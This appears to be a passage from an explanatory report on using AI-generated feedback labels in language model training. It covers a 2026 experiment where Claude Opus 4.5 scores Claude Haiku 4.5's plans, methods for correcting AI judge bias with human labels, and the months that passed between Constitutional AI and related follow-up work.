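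In some experiments, an AI model also takes the role of the human expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scores and comments on them as the "expert", using up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Although AI labels became popular because they were cheap, the researchers treat training entirely on Opus's scores as impractical and look for ways to use fewer.

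Human labels are still useful for checking AI labels. The 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the size and effect of the AI judge's bias as central questions. It describes recent work that uses a small set of careful human labels to correct a large set of AI labels.

### The lags

ALMoST and AlpacaFarm appeared five months after *Constitutional AI*. RLCD, whose baseline partially replicated Anthropic's labeling stage, appeared after seven months, and Google's direct comparison of AI and human labels appeared after nine. UltraFeedback followed after ten months, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* after thirteen, and online AI feedback after fourteen. None of these groups reproduced Anthropic's whole procedure.

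GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a more informative starting point for the projects that used it. AlpacaFarm came out two months later and UltraFeedback seven months later.
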